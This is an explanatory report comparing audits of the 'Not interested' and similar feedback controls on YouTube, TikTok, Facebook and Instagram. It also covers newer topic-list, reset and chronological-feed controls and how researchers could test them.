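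The accounts in the two audits also differed in what they watched after pressing the buttons. Mozilla's participants went on using YouTube as usual, and some presumably watched videos similar to ones they had rejected. The sock puppets pressing "Not interested" watched nothing during those 40 rounds, so no new viewing contradicted their signals. Most also had little earlier viewing to outweigh, because a sock puppet had watched 40 videos, while a real participant may have had years of history. The homepage relies mainly on watch history, so this difference in viewing is probably one of the larger reasons the audits' results differ.

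Mozilla's participants, including those in the placebo group, could also press YouTube's own buttons. Liu and colleagues identify this as a possible source of contamination. If people with the placebo button sometimes used the real "Not interested" button too, their recommendations would improve and the measured effect of Mozilla's button would shrink.

The two audits also measured different outcomes. Mozilla counted pairs of similar videos, while the Michigan team measured the share of the homepage that came from channels on a topic. A music video on an alt-right channel would count towards the Michigan figure, but Mozilla's students might have called it acceptable. The Michigan topics also filled between 18% and 42% of the homepage when the sock puppets began pressing "Not interested", because they had watched little else. An ordinary user's dislikes are less concentrated on one topic.

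Mozilla's headline figures combine the homepage with the sidebar beside a playing video, while the 88% covers only the homepage. If each place had half the recommendations and unwanted videos were equally common in both, a button that removed 88% of them from one and none from the other would remove 44% overall. But Mozilla found that the buttons worked only slightly better on the homepage, so including the sidebar can't fully explain the gap between the two audits.

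The timing of the measurements explains less of the difference between the audits than it might seem to. Mozilla followed recommendations for weeks or months after a press, while the average Michigan sock puppet finished its whole run in under six hours. Mozilla compared recommendations made within a week of a rejection, within four weeks and later, and found no significant change in the buttons' effectiveness. An effect that fades could still explain the different results, but the fading would have to happen mostly within the first week. The Michigan team cleared each account's activity as soon as it had finished measuring, so nobody knows whether the effect it found would have lasted until the next morning.

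Google's engineers have seen a similar contrast within a single system. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) cite Mozilla's report when they say that users expect a quick response to negative feedback. On an unnamed short-form video platform with billions of users, they changed the model that picks a few hundred candidate videos to be ranked. The model usually learned only which videos people had responded to well, so they also trained it to learn from dislikes which videos not to pick.

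They tested it on simulated users who each watched 50 recommended videos in a row. At the last video, the simulation split into two branches. The user watched for the same long time in both, but then pressed "Dislike" in only one. With the new model, the dislike reduced the share of similar videos among the next candidates by 61%. The reduction was 23% when the model received dislikes as an input but was not trained to avoid disliked videos.

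In a live experiment with real users, the new model reduced the rate at which people disliked videos on the homepage by 2.4%, and repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61% from the simulation, which measured candidates immediately after a dislike. The live test counted dislikes by everybody, including people who had never pressed the button before, and other parts of the live system were already responding to dislikes. Still, the same change had a large effect in a controlled test and a modest one in ordinary use. The simulation also suggests that one press can have a large immediate effect on one stage of a recommender, so the number of presses may matter less than the calculation above suggests.

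The number of presses and the lack of any further viewing seem to be the most likely main causes of the gap, but no experiment has separated them. That would require groups of sock puppets that press once, five times or forty times, with half of each group continuing to watch the topic. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023) argue in *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that design choices of this kind are one reason audits of YouTube contradict each other. Some audits have found that the site favours popular material over niche channels, while others have found that it promotes niche and extremist channels.

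For a YouTube user, the practical difference between the audits is effort. Someone who spends an afternoon rejecting every video on a subject, and watches none of them, can probably clear most of that subject from the homepage. Someone who watches as usual and presses the button now and then should expect much less. People rarely flagged videos in the Kuaishou data from De Toni and colleagues, which suggests that hardly anyone behaves like the sock puppets.

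### Why the buttons changed places

The audits' disagreement about which button works best is harder to explain. Mozilla found "Don't recommend channel" the most effective and "Not interested" the least. In the Michigan audit, "Not interested" came first and "Don't recommend channel" third. Deleting videos from the watch history came second in both. Pressing the buttons more often can't explain the disagreement by itself, because it should have made both buttons more effective.

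The two teams defined unwanted videos differently, which probably explains part of the difference in their results. One press of "Don't recommend channel" can remove a whole channel, and videos from the same channel are often similar, so the button does well in Mozilla's count of similar pairs. The Michigan topics covered many channels, and the sock puppets could reject only one channel at a time. But "Don't recommend channel" was still the most effective button when Mozilla looked only at pairs of videos from different channels. Mozilla suggested that YouTube may treat the press as a more general complaint, or that people who see less of a channel also click on fewer videos like it.

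The extension's substitute dislikes may also have affected Mozilla's results. If many of the "Not interested" presses reached YouTube as dislikes, that would explain why the two groups had nearly the same result (11% and 12%). In the Michigan audit, the two signals had very different effects. Disliking reduced the topic by 45% or 30%, depending on whether the sock puppet disliked videos it had already watched or newly recommended ones. Knowing how often the extension substituted a dislike would settle the question, but Mozilla's account of its methods doesn't give the number.

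Chance is a less likely explanation. At the end of the Michigan audit, the "Not interested" group had 7 on-topic videos out of 200, and the "Don't recommend channel" group had 36. Ten videos on one homepage are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 200 separate observations, but the "Not interested" group ended with fewer on-topic videos in all four topics.

### No newer test of the buttons

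Both audits are now more than four years old, and there appears to be no independent test of YouTube's buttons from 2025 or 2026. Recent audits of the site address other questions. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) examines which languages YouTube promotes to users in Kyrgyzstan, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) examines whether tracking on other websites affects its recommendations. The closest recent equivalent is *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026). They point out that the change an audit detects can be far smaller than the one users expected, which applies equally to YouTube.

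More recently, the accounting firm EY audited YouTube's recommendation settings under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to pay for outside audits. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines the audit reports, EY said that it had inspected recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options influence the system's main parameters. That conclusion would fit a change of either 11% or 88%.

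In December 2025, YouTube was testing a version of Shorts, its short-video feed, that combined "Dislike" and "Not interested" into a single menu entry. Some users saw it labeled "Dislike" and others "Not interested" (Gutelle, 2025, *YouTube hid the dislike button. Now it's considering a name change*). YouTube wanted to know whether people use the two terms interchangeably. In the Michigan audit, the two buttons had different effects on YouTube's homepage.

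## How long the effect lasts on TikTok and Facebook

Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested what happens when someone rejects a subject and later starts watching it again, a question the YouTube audits left open. They ran the test on TikTok's mobile app in March and April 2025. Pressing "Not interested" sharply reduced the number of videos on an unwanted topic. When the accounts then watched videos on the topic without rejecting them, the topic came back in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 runs when the accounts had previously only skipped the videos. The evidence from Facebook is much weaker and comes mainly from one Polish woman who spent a week rejecting posts about illness and death and saw no improvement.

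### Copying an account's past

Mozilla compared thousands of volunteers to estimate what YouTube would have recommended without a button press. Kaplan and colleagues instead copied accounts, a technique they call cloning.

TikTok's app sends messages to the company's servers recording which videos a person watches and which they skip. The researchers recorded these messages from one account, changed them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok again. This gave the new account the same viewing history on TikTok's servers as the original, though it had never played the videos. The researchers could make several copies, have each behave differently, and run them at the same time. If a copy that pressed "Not interested" then got fewer cooking videos than a copy that kept watching, earlier viewing and changes in what people were posting could not explain the difference,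 so it had to come from the copies' behaviour or from chance.

To check that cloning worked, the researchers made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and set up three accounts with no history. They fetched each account's next 200 recommendations without sending TikTok any signal that the videos had been watched or skipped, because playing more videos would have changed the feeds. The copies got far more cooking videos than the accounts with no history. The copies' feeds varied because TikTok's recommendations are partly random, but they were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and from each other's.

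### Three phases of 200 videos

Kaplan and colleagues chose three topics: cooking videos, which are common and mostly harmless; fitness videos, which can promote unrealistic body ideals; and sports betting videos, which can encourage gambling.

In the first phase, one account per topic searched for its topic and watched the first 25 results. Each account then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on its topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT used the videos' descriptions, hashtags and similar text to decide which were on the topic. It agreed with human labellers on 94% to 96% of videos but missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the feeds probably contained more cooking than the results show.

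TikTok picked up the new interests quickly. Cooking and sports betting each made up 89 of 200 videos, and fitness made up 76. An account that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three each on fitness and betting.

In the second phase, the researchers made four copies of each topic's account. Two skipped every video, and the other two pressed "Not interested" on every video about the topic. In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before, while the other watched the topic's videos without rejecting them. Each phase again lasted 200 videos, and the researchers ran the second and third phases five times per topic.

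All five runs on a topic started from copies of the same first-phase account, so they show how much the results vary between attempts, but not how much they would vary between people with different histories. The copies also left out the 25 search results, because cloning could reproduce only viewing in the For You feed.

### What a press did to cooking videos

Before the main runs, the researchers tested the signals on cooking alone. They used six copies of a cooking account, two for each kind of behaviour, and counted the cooking videos among the 400 that each pair received.

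| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share of cooking videos by 47.5% compared with watching, and pressing the button cut it by 84.4%. The two accounts that pressed it got about as few cooking videos as accounts with no interest in cooking. The two were shown 19 cooking videos between them, so each had to press the button only about ten times.

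To judge whether such a difference could be chance, Kaplan and colleagues used a two-proportion test. It divides the difference between two shares by the amount of random variation one would expect if there were no real difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of videos, and p is the share in both groups combined. For watching against pressing, p is 141 out of 800, or 0.176, so

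z = (0.305 − 0.0475) / √(0.176 × 0.824 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 9.6

The researchers required 99% confidence, which corresponds to a z of about 2.6. A z of 9.6 would normally rule out chance.

However, the test assumes that the 800 videos are independent, and videos in one feed aren't. TikTok chooses each video partly based on how the account responded to earlier ones. If an account happens to get two cooking videos early on and watches both, it will probably get more, so one chance event can add many videos to the count. Four hundred videos from two accounts therefore contain much less information than one video from each of 400 accounts.

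If the 200 videos in one feed carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the z for watching against pressing falls from 9.6 to about 3.0, which is still statistically significant. The z for skipping against pressing falls from 5.2 to about 1.7, which is not. The 20 is only an illustration, because two accounts per condition are too few to estimate the right number. Treating each account, rather than each video, as one observation is even stricter. Four accounts can be divided into a watching pair and a pressing pair in six ways, so even if both watching accounts got more cooking videos than both pressing accounts, that would happen by chance one time in six.

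The 15 main runs are stronger evidence that pressing works better than skipping. In ten of them (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting), the accounts that pressed got significantly fewer videos on the topic than the accounts that skipped. The other five showed no significant difference. The researchers repeated the same test for each run, so any single result is doubtful. But chance results should favour skipping about as often as pressing, and skipping did not do significantly better in any run.

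### Two signals at once

The accounts watched the video before pressing "Not interested", so TikTok received both a sign of interest and a rejection for the same video. The sign of interest may have been strong, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a whole video affected later recommendations much more than watching part of it.

Comparing the accounts that pressed the button with those that kept watching isolates the button's effect, because both groups watched the videos. The comparison with accounts that skipped videos is less clean, since those accounts neither watched nor pressed. If skipping worked better in some run, it would be unclear whether the button was weak or watching had cancelled its effect. A person who rejects a video as soon as it appears might get a stronger effect than the audit found, although the cooking test left little room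 for improvement.

### What brought the videos back

Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had switched to watching videos on the topic got significantly more of them than its paired account, which was still skipping them or pressing the button.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
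| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A relapse under this definition can be fairly mild. If the twin got five videos on the topic out of 200, 17 would count as a relapse. The paper's abstract describes the feeds of many accounts as "dominated" by the topic again, which is more than the test requires. Each result also comes from comparing one account with just one other, so the lack of independence between videos is a bigger problem here than in the cooking test.

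The "Not interested" button seems to prevent relapses better than skipping, with 5 relapses against 11, but this is uncertain. If both worked equally well and the runs were independent, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time. The accounts that had pressed the button also tended to start the third phase with fewer videos on the topic, so they had fewer chances to watch one and revive the topic within 200 videos. A longer third phase might have produced more relapses.

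But the topic may be less likely to return for someone who keeps rejecting it for longer than these accounts did. The researchers limited the second phase to 200 videos partly because too many rejections might have left no videos on the topic for the accounts to watch afterwards.

The accounts that relapsed in the TikTok audit were watching every video they recognised as being on the topic. Those that had pressed "Not interested" had watched such videos all along, but in the third phase they stopped rejecting them afterwards. The audit therefore didn't test whether the effect wears off as soon as a person stops pressing the button. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, the university's own news story, suggests that it does by reporting that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping" and that users may need to keep pressing, though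 it mentions the accounts' viewing further down.

A person who is tired of a topic would more likely press the button for a while and then scroll past whatever was left. No account did this, but skipping reduced the topic even without the button, so scrolling past probably wouldn't bring it back, at least not quickly.

The researchers ran the third phase on the same day as the second, although the story also presents it as a test of long-term effectiveness. The audit therefore shows how well a rejection holds up against contrary behaviour a few hours later at most, but not whether the effect fades over weeks, with or without further viewing. TikTok may also have changed since the spring of 2025. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that audits of the app are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

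### A change of mind or a lapse

Whether a relapse is a failure depends on why the person started watching again. Someone who rejected cooking videos while on a diet might want recipes again afterwards. The feed should then follow the new behaviour, and the person would be annoyed to have to find and delete a rejection from months ago. In the third phase, the accounts watched one video on the topic after another and rejected none, so TikTok had good reason to treat this as renewed interest.

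Suppose someone who is trying to give up betting rejects every betting video for a week, then watches several to the end one bad evening. They are still interested in betting, which is why they rejected the videos. Rejecting them is useful only if it keeps working after an evening like this. If the recommender treats that evening's viewing as a new preference, it shows them more of the videos they asked not to see.

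TikTok receives much the same data from both people, so it can't reliably tell them apart by what they watch. If it keeps applying the old rejection, the cook misses some recipes, but if it drops the rejection, the gambler could lose far more. That is a good reason to give rejections more weight than viewing when the subject is potentially harmful. After a few betting videos, a platform could also show the user their earlier rejection and let them keep or withdraw it.

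Betting relapsed less often than the other topics, in 3 of 10 comparisons against 7 for cooking and 6 for fitness, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. TikTok's guidelines restrict gambling content, which may have limited what the accounts could be offered. However, a scarcity of videos doesn't obviously explain the difference, since fitness was just as rare as betting in the feed of the account that skipped everything.

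### One week of rejections on Facebook

People who find a subject distressing probably have the most need for a rejection to last. In June and July 2023, the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon studied one of them, a woman with an anxiety disorder centred on health, under the pseudonym Joanna (Panoptykon Foundation, *Martwisz się o zdrowie?*, 2023). She had complained that Facebook kept suggesting posts about disease and sudden death, including one about a 29-year-old whose back pain turned out to be inoperable lung cancer. Piotr Sapiezynski, who also worked on the TikTok audit, led the study (Wróblewska, *Algorithms of trauma 2*, 2023).

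In just under two months, Joanna's feed contained more than 2,500 posts labelled as suggestions. Of these, 1,416, or about 56%, were on subjects she considered toxic, an average of 27 a day. For one week, whenever she saw a post about death or illness, she pressed the button to indicate that she didn't want to see it. She then stopped and waited for the feed to improve. By her account it didn't, and she sometimes got more than a dozen posts in a week about the same accident or murder.

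If that week was typical, Joanna rejected nearly 200 posts. The TikTok accounts in the cooking test each needed about ten presses to clear most of a topic, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain her results. Her longer history may explain them better, since the cloned accounts had a history of just 200 videos and a long-standing Facebook user's feed draws on far more. Sapiezynski similarly told Panoptykon Foundation that, despite the rejections, her past activity still resembled that of people who engage with such posts. If she also lingered on posts that frightened her, she would have kept sending Facebook implicit signals of interest.

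Panoptykon also suggests that pressing the button counts as engagement and so leads Facebook to show more of the same content. This explanation is less convincing, because Meta tells users that hiding a post trains its systems to deliver fewer posts like it, and a ranking formula can easily give a rejection a negative weight. The case study can't show which explanation is right.

A test of one person also can't show that the button did nothing, because Joanna couldn't be compared with someone who had the same history but left the button alone. If local news sites published more stories about deaths after her week of pressing, the button could have removed many posts without her noticing any change. The 56% doesn't help, because it covers the whole period instead of comparing the weeks before and after. Joanna had also complained about her feed before the study began, so she may not be a typical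 user. Still, she used the control more diligently than most people ever will, and any effect it had was too small for her to notice.

A 2021 Panoptykon case study had a similar result with Facebook's advertising settings. According to EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, changing the settings did not appear to affect how often the user saw the most troubling ads, which were about the health of babies and unborn children.

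Facebook may not promise a lasting effect. One user complained in 2024 that Facebook promised in its confirmation message to show fewer posts of the rejected kind only "for a while". The complaint appears in *Facebook's Content Filtering System Criticized* (2024), one of the user submissions that Deceptive Patterns collects but doesn't verify. It is consistent, however, with Meta's own description of "Show less" as temporary. Panoptykon announced a second round of its study to check whether anything had changed after August 2023. There appears to be no newer independent test of Facebook's button.

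### A newer test on Instagram

*Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) reports a more recent but rougher test on Instagram. The children's advocacy group Fairplay published it with several partners, including the former Meta employee Arturo Béjar. Testers set up Teen Accounts, Instagram's restricted accounts for minors, and tried 47 safety features in March 2025 and again in June and July. They found that using "Not interested" did not significantly change the type of content Instagram recommended. The accounts still received sexual and violent videos and content promoting self-harm.

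"Significantly" can't have its statistical meaning here, because Fairplay tested whether each feature worked as Meta had described it and did not measure how often harmful content appeared in the feeds. If the button had reduced violent videos from ten in every hundred to five, the account would still have been getting the same type of content, and a tester who wasn't counting could easily have missed the difference. The finding is also compatible with Meta's statement to users that its recommendation systems take feedback from the button into account, since that statement doesn't specify how much the feed will change. Meta told reporters that the report misrepresents its work on teen safety, according to TribLive.

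Cloned accounts could show how long the effect lasts on both of Meta's apps, but copying the method would take considerable work. Kaplan and colleagues had to get round the TikTok app's encryption and work out how it reports viewing before they could send a false history. Researchers would have to do the same from scratch for Meta's apps.

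## Topic lists, resets and written instructions

When a user presses "Not interested", the platform has to infer what they objected to. Newer controls let people name the subject, either by editing a list of topics or by writing a request in ordinary language. The platform then combines this input with its record of what they watch. Companies disclose little about how they weigh the two.

### Naming the subject

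Instagram's Your Algorithm began in Reels, then expanded to Explore, a page of recommended posts, in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. In Good Morning America's *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature* (2025), Instagram vice president Tessa Lyons says users can remove any interests that the feature's AI-generated summary gets wrong. Instagram describes the feature as one system, so a change made in Reels also applies in Explore and the main feed, but users have no such assurance when they press "Not interested".

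The Facebook version, announced on 13 October 2026, adds a chatbot prompt. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", and that people can answer in their own words. This could make a press much less ambiguous. For example, someone could write that they never want to see car crashes but have nothing against the channel.

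Users of Threads, Meta's text-based app, can write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request adjusts the feed for three days. The feature launched in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Three days is about right for Meta's examples, a live basketball game and a TV show the user hasn't caught up on, but someone with a lasting dislike would have to post the request about 120 times a year.

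They would also have to do it in public. The woman in Panoptykon's Facebook study would have had to announce that posts about illness upset her to use this feature. People can apply somebody else's request to their own feed by reposting it, so they don't have to write one themselves, but the repost is also public.

TikTok's Manage Topics only lets users turn a fixed set of broad subjects up or down, though keyword filters let them be more specific. Meta has similarly broad settings for political and sensitive content. YouTube's closest equivalent to a written request is its experimental custom feed. X's description of its For You pipeline includes no step that reads a written request.

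### From a sentence to a ranking change

Meta has explained parts of how its version works. The rest of this account describes how such systems usually work, and details may differ between platforms.

X and other recommenders represent each post as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar posts have similar embeddings. According to ByteByteGo's *How to Fight Clickbait*, a keyword system links "electrical engineering" only to posts containing those words, while embeddings made by a language model can also link it to posts about renewable energy infrastructure.

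The posts a person has watched tend to form clusters of similar embeddings. A language model can use examples from a cluster to name it, such as "Running", and the user edits the list of names. These names are only rough summaries, so a person who removes "Running" to avoid advice on injuries could also lose race footage and shoe reviews.

When the user types a topic, the system can turn the text into an embedding and compare it with those of posts. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "snowboarding" is (0.9, 0.4), and so is a snowboarding clip. A skiing clip is (0.8, 0.5) and a video about baking bread is (0.1, −0.7). Comparing the lists as X does, by multiplying and adding, gives

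snowboarding clip: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.97

skiing clip: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92

bread video: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.7) = −0.19

In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic and then opened Reels. The first clip was tagged "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. The recommender may have scored the skiing clip almost as high as a snowboarding clip.

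The system also has to work out whether a person wants more or less of a topic, since "no more snowboarding" and "more snowboarding" differ by only one word. Instagram avoids this problem with separate fields for more and less. Facebook uses large language models to interpret what people write, according to *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands by the software vendor Postoria.

Some requests don't correspond to a subject. When the Engadget reporter asked to see less of "ads", Instagram returned an error and suggested trying another topic, so it seems to check entries against a set of topics it recognises. It accepted "AI", but the reporter expected this to affect videos about AI, not videos made with it. A request for fewer posts that make the user anxious would probably be even harder to meet, because such posts could be about anything.

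Finally, the request has to enter the ranking. If it changes only the scores, it can only reorder posts the system has already gathered, which won't help someone who asks for sailing videos if none were gathered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers that helps to find videos matching a person's interests and also gives those with high predicted interest a "modest boost" in the final score. Topic edits may enter the ranking in the same way, but Meta's description covers only the surveys.

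### When a request and a viewing history conflict

Unlike keyword filters and mutes, topic requests generally don't override a viewing history. On Facebook, stated preferences supplement the existing signals. Postoria points out that Meta's October announcement contains no formula for weighting them. In November, Meta said that when a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

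A newly added topic needs some extra weight because the user has no history of watching it. Suppose someone who has mostly watched car crash videos adds sailing, and the extra weight brings in some sailing videos. If they watch these, they will have a history of watching sailing by the time the extra weight runs out. If they skip them and watch the crash videos to the end, their behaviour will show an interest only in crashes, and the sailing videos will probably gradually disappear.

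In this example, the viewing history eventually outweighs the added topic. That is fine for someone who was only curious about sailing, but not for someone who added it to get away from videos they find hard to stop watching. Removing a topic may work differently, since the detail about extra weight covers only added topics.

Instagram also has a commercial reason to limit how much users' requests change their recommendations. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* argues that recommended Reels are driving the growth in engagement, so people might use Reels less if they chose the topics themselves. The columnist thought the risk was small because most people would never use the control.

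For a conflict with actual numbers, it is necessary to look at a research system whose designers published its formula. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, ranked political news articles by

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the stated profile

The stated profile records how interested a reader is in each of 11 topics and which political stance they prefer on each. The match is the average of topic similarity and stance similarity.

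Suppose a reader asks for more articles about taxes than about guns but keeps up-voting the gun articles. The model predicts a 95% chance of an up-vote for a gun article and 30% for a tax article. The gun article's match with the reader's stated profile is 0.55, and the tax article's is 0.65.

guns: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.71

taxes: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.51

The gun article wins, even though the stated profile has the larger weight, because the two articles differ much more in their predicted up-votes than in their matches. If the reader turns guns down further, so that the matches become 0.25 and 0.75, the tax article wins by 0.57 to 0.53. But if the two weights were swapped, the gun article would win even after that change, by 0.67 to 0.48. Users therefore learn very little from a platform's assurance that it takes stated preferences into account unless it also publishes the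 weights and the range of each score.

### News readers with sliders

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues tested their system on 102 American voters between September and December 2021. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had sliders to set the amount and political stance of the articles they saw on each topic.

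The sliders showed the current make-up of the reader's 200 top-ranked articles. When a reader moved one, the system searched for profile values that would produce the requested mix, re-ranked the articles and updated the display. Readers could see at once whether a change had worked, which few commercial controls allow.

Participants voted on 30 articles in a session of about an hour. Every article had a rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative), and the researchers compared the 200 top-ranked articles before and after the session. This comparison measures what the system would recommend, but participants read only a small part of it.

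Extremeness is the average distance of those ratings from zero. The table groups participants by how extreme their articles were at the start.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Difference from votes only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | +0.28 | 0.034 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.31 | 0.023 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.39 | 0.024 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.103 |

People who started with fairly extreme articles used the sliders to move towards the centre, and those who started near the centre moved slightly away from it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large in that direction if the sliders had no effect. Because the researchers tested several hypotheses, they also applied a stricter threshold of 0.0125. None of the differences between the two halves meets it on any measure. Each row except the last compares only about 17 people with 17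 others, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The design also gave the sliders an advantage. Without them, 60% of an article's score came from a fixed profile based on an initial questionnaire, and participants' votes affected only the other 40%. People with sliders had access to the whole formula, so it's not surprising that they moved their feeds further.

The sliders did not prevent the political mix from narrowing. The researchers' diversity measure is 0 if all the articles have the same rating and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five ratings. Diversity fell by 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them. A feed can become less extreme and less diverse at the same time. For example, a feed split evenly between the two extremes has an extremeness of 2 and a diversity of 0.43, while one made up entirely of centrist articles scores 0 on both.

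Participants with sliders said they enjoyed the system less, although earlier research usually finds that control raises satisfaction. They also felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. Participants without sliders mostly agreed at first that they had seen diverse articles, but many changed their minds when the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' ratings. This is some evidence that people can't judge the mix of their own feed just by reading it.

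The participants were paid and read articles at least a year old on a system built for the study. The results show that people will use such controls in different directions, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a commercial platform, where years of viewing history may outweigh a user's request.

### What people select and what they open

A topic list is useful only if people can describe what they want in a few categories. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) examined this using a mobile news app's logs from January to June 2026. The audit compared the articles people opened with their preferences and with the app's recommendations.

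"Preference" here means the categories and sources that users selected in the app, not interests inferred from their clicks. The audit also uses a second version of this measure, in which each category has a weight that users set when they sign up and can change later. The app stores only the current profile, which some people may have updated to match what they were already opening.

Of the 698 users with enough data, 77% had selected the category they opened most, but 62% would still have a match if selections were swapped between users at random. The selections also missed much of the variety in what people opened. Park compared each person's selections with their three most-opened categories, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. Someone who selected politics, business and sport but mostly opened politics, crime and health would score 1/5, or 0.2, which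 was also the median in the audit.

A platform could use this finding to defend treating topic lists as advice, because following them strictly would have hidden many articles that people chose to open. That argument is reasonable for topics a person forgot to select, but much weaker for topics they deliberately removed, which they may have removed because they kept opening articles about them. The logs record only that someone opened an article, not whether they read it or were glad they had.

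The app's recommendations accounted for little of what people opened. When the logs contained a recommended list for the day of a click, the clicked article was on that list 11.3% of the time. A list drawn at random from all the articles recommended to anyone that day would have included it 9.1% of the time. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, so even a perfect control over the recommended list might leave most of a person's news unchanged. This limitation matters less on TikTok, where the recommended feed is most of the app.

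Park observed ordinary use and changed nobody's settings, so the audit can't show what happens when someone edits their topics. Its main comparisons also leave out how closely the recommendations follow the selected categories, which is the comparison most relevant to user control.

### Starting again

A reset sets aside a user's viewing history so that it no longer conflicts with their requests. TikTok introduced one in 2023 that makes the For You feed resemble a new account's. Instagram added one in late 2024 that covers Explore, Reels and the main feed. Both resets keep the accounts the user follows, and the platforms then start personalising again from what the user watches.

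The closest thing to a reset on YouTube is deleting the watch history, which was the second most effective strategy in the Michigan audit. It was much less effective for antitheism than for the other topics. The audit used so few sock puppets that this exception could be chance, but it could also mean that YouTube keeps using other data after the watch history is deleted.

How long a reset lasts depends on what the person does next. In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, new accounts that searched for a topic and kept watching videos about it soon found that topic in about two of every five videos they were shown. People who don't search for an old topic would probably see it return more slowly, but anyone whose habits haven't changed is likely to see much of the old feed return.

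A reset is also a crude tool for someone who only wants to stop seeing car crashes, because it discards all their other interests. It may work better with a topic list, since someone who resets the feed and immediately enters the topics they want would leave the platform with very little past behaviour to weigh against the request.

### How to test the new controls

Instagram says that recommendations adapt when users edit their topics, and Facebook says its feed updates "in real time". These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't include how much changes. The Engadget reporter was surprised by how quickly Reels seemed to respond, but this was one person's impression of one clip, in January, when winter sports videos are common anyway.

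A proper test could use cloned accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. Researchers would give ten accounts the same history of watching car crashes, then have five of them remove that topic. The other five would remove an unrelated topic, in case any edit disturbs the feed. All ten would then behave identically. Suppose every account that removed crashes then got fewer crash videos than every account that didn't. The probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to divide ten accounts into two groups of five.

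The accounts would need to keep watching crashes whenever they appeared, because platforms disclose least about what happens when users' viewing conflicts with their stated preferences. Another set of accounts should skip the crashes, to show how much of the result depends on viewing. Researchers should measure the feeds again after a day, a week and a month, especially on Facebook, where the extra weight for added topics expires. For Dear Algo, the important measurement would be on the fourth day.

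People would have to judge the videos without seeing the platform's labels, because otherwise a skiing clip tagged "snowboarding" would count as a success. These judges should also count closely related videos, such as street racing for someone who removed car crashes, to find out whether the control covers what the user meant. For written requests, researchers could word the same request in several ways and check whether the feeds change by similar amounts.

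Meta could measure the effect of an edit more easily than any outsider. It could delay that effect for a small random group of users, much as Mozilla did with its placebo button, and publish the difference between their feeds and everyone else's.

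## Switching the personalised feed off

Some controls replace the platform's ranking algorithm instead of giving it another signal. The most familiar is the chronological feed, which researchers have tested in two large experiments, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023. In both, moving people to a chronological feed greatly changed what they saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On Facebook, it also increased the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources.

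### What takes the ranker's place

| Feed | What it removes | What orders the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Ranking by predicted engagement, and usually posts from strangers | Time of posting |
| Following-only | Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow | Time, or the platform's ranker |
| Non-profiled | Ranking based on a profile of the user | Anything else, such as time or overall popularity |
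| Third-party | The platform's ranker | Rules chosen by whoever made the feed |

One feed can fit several of these descriptions. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) says that most Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram can now choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, which fits the first three descriptions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. TikTok introduced one in the EU in 2023 but told Tubefilter (2023) that it had no plans to offer it elsewhere.

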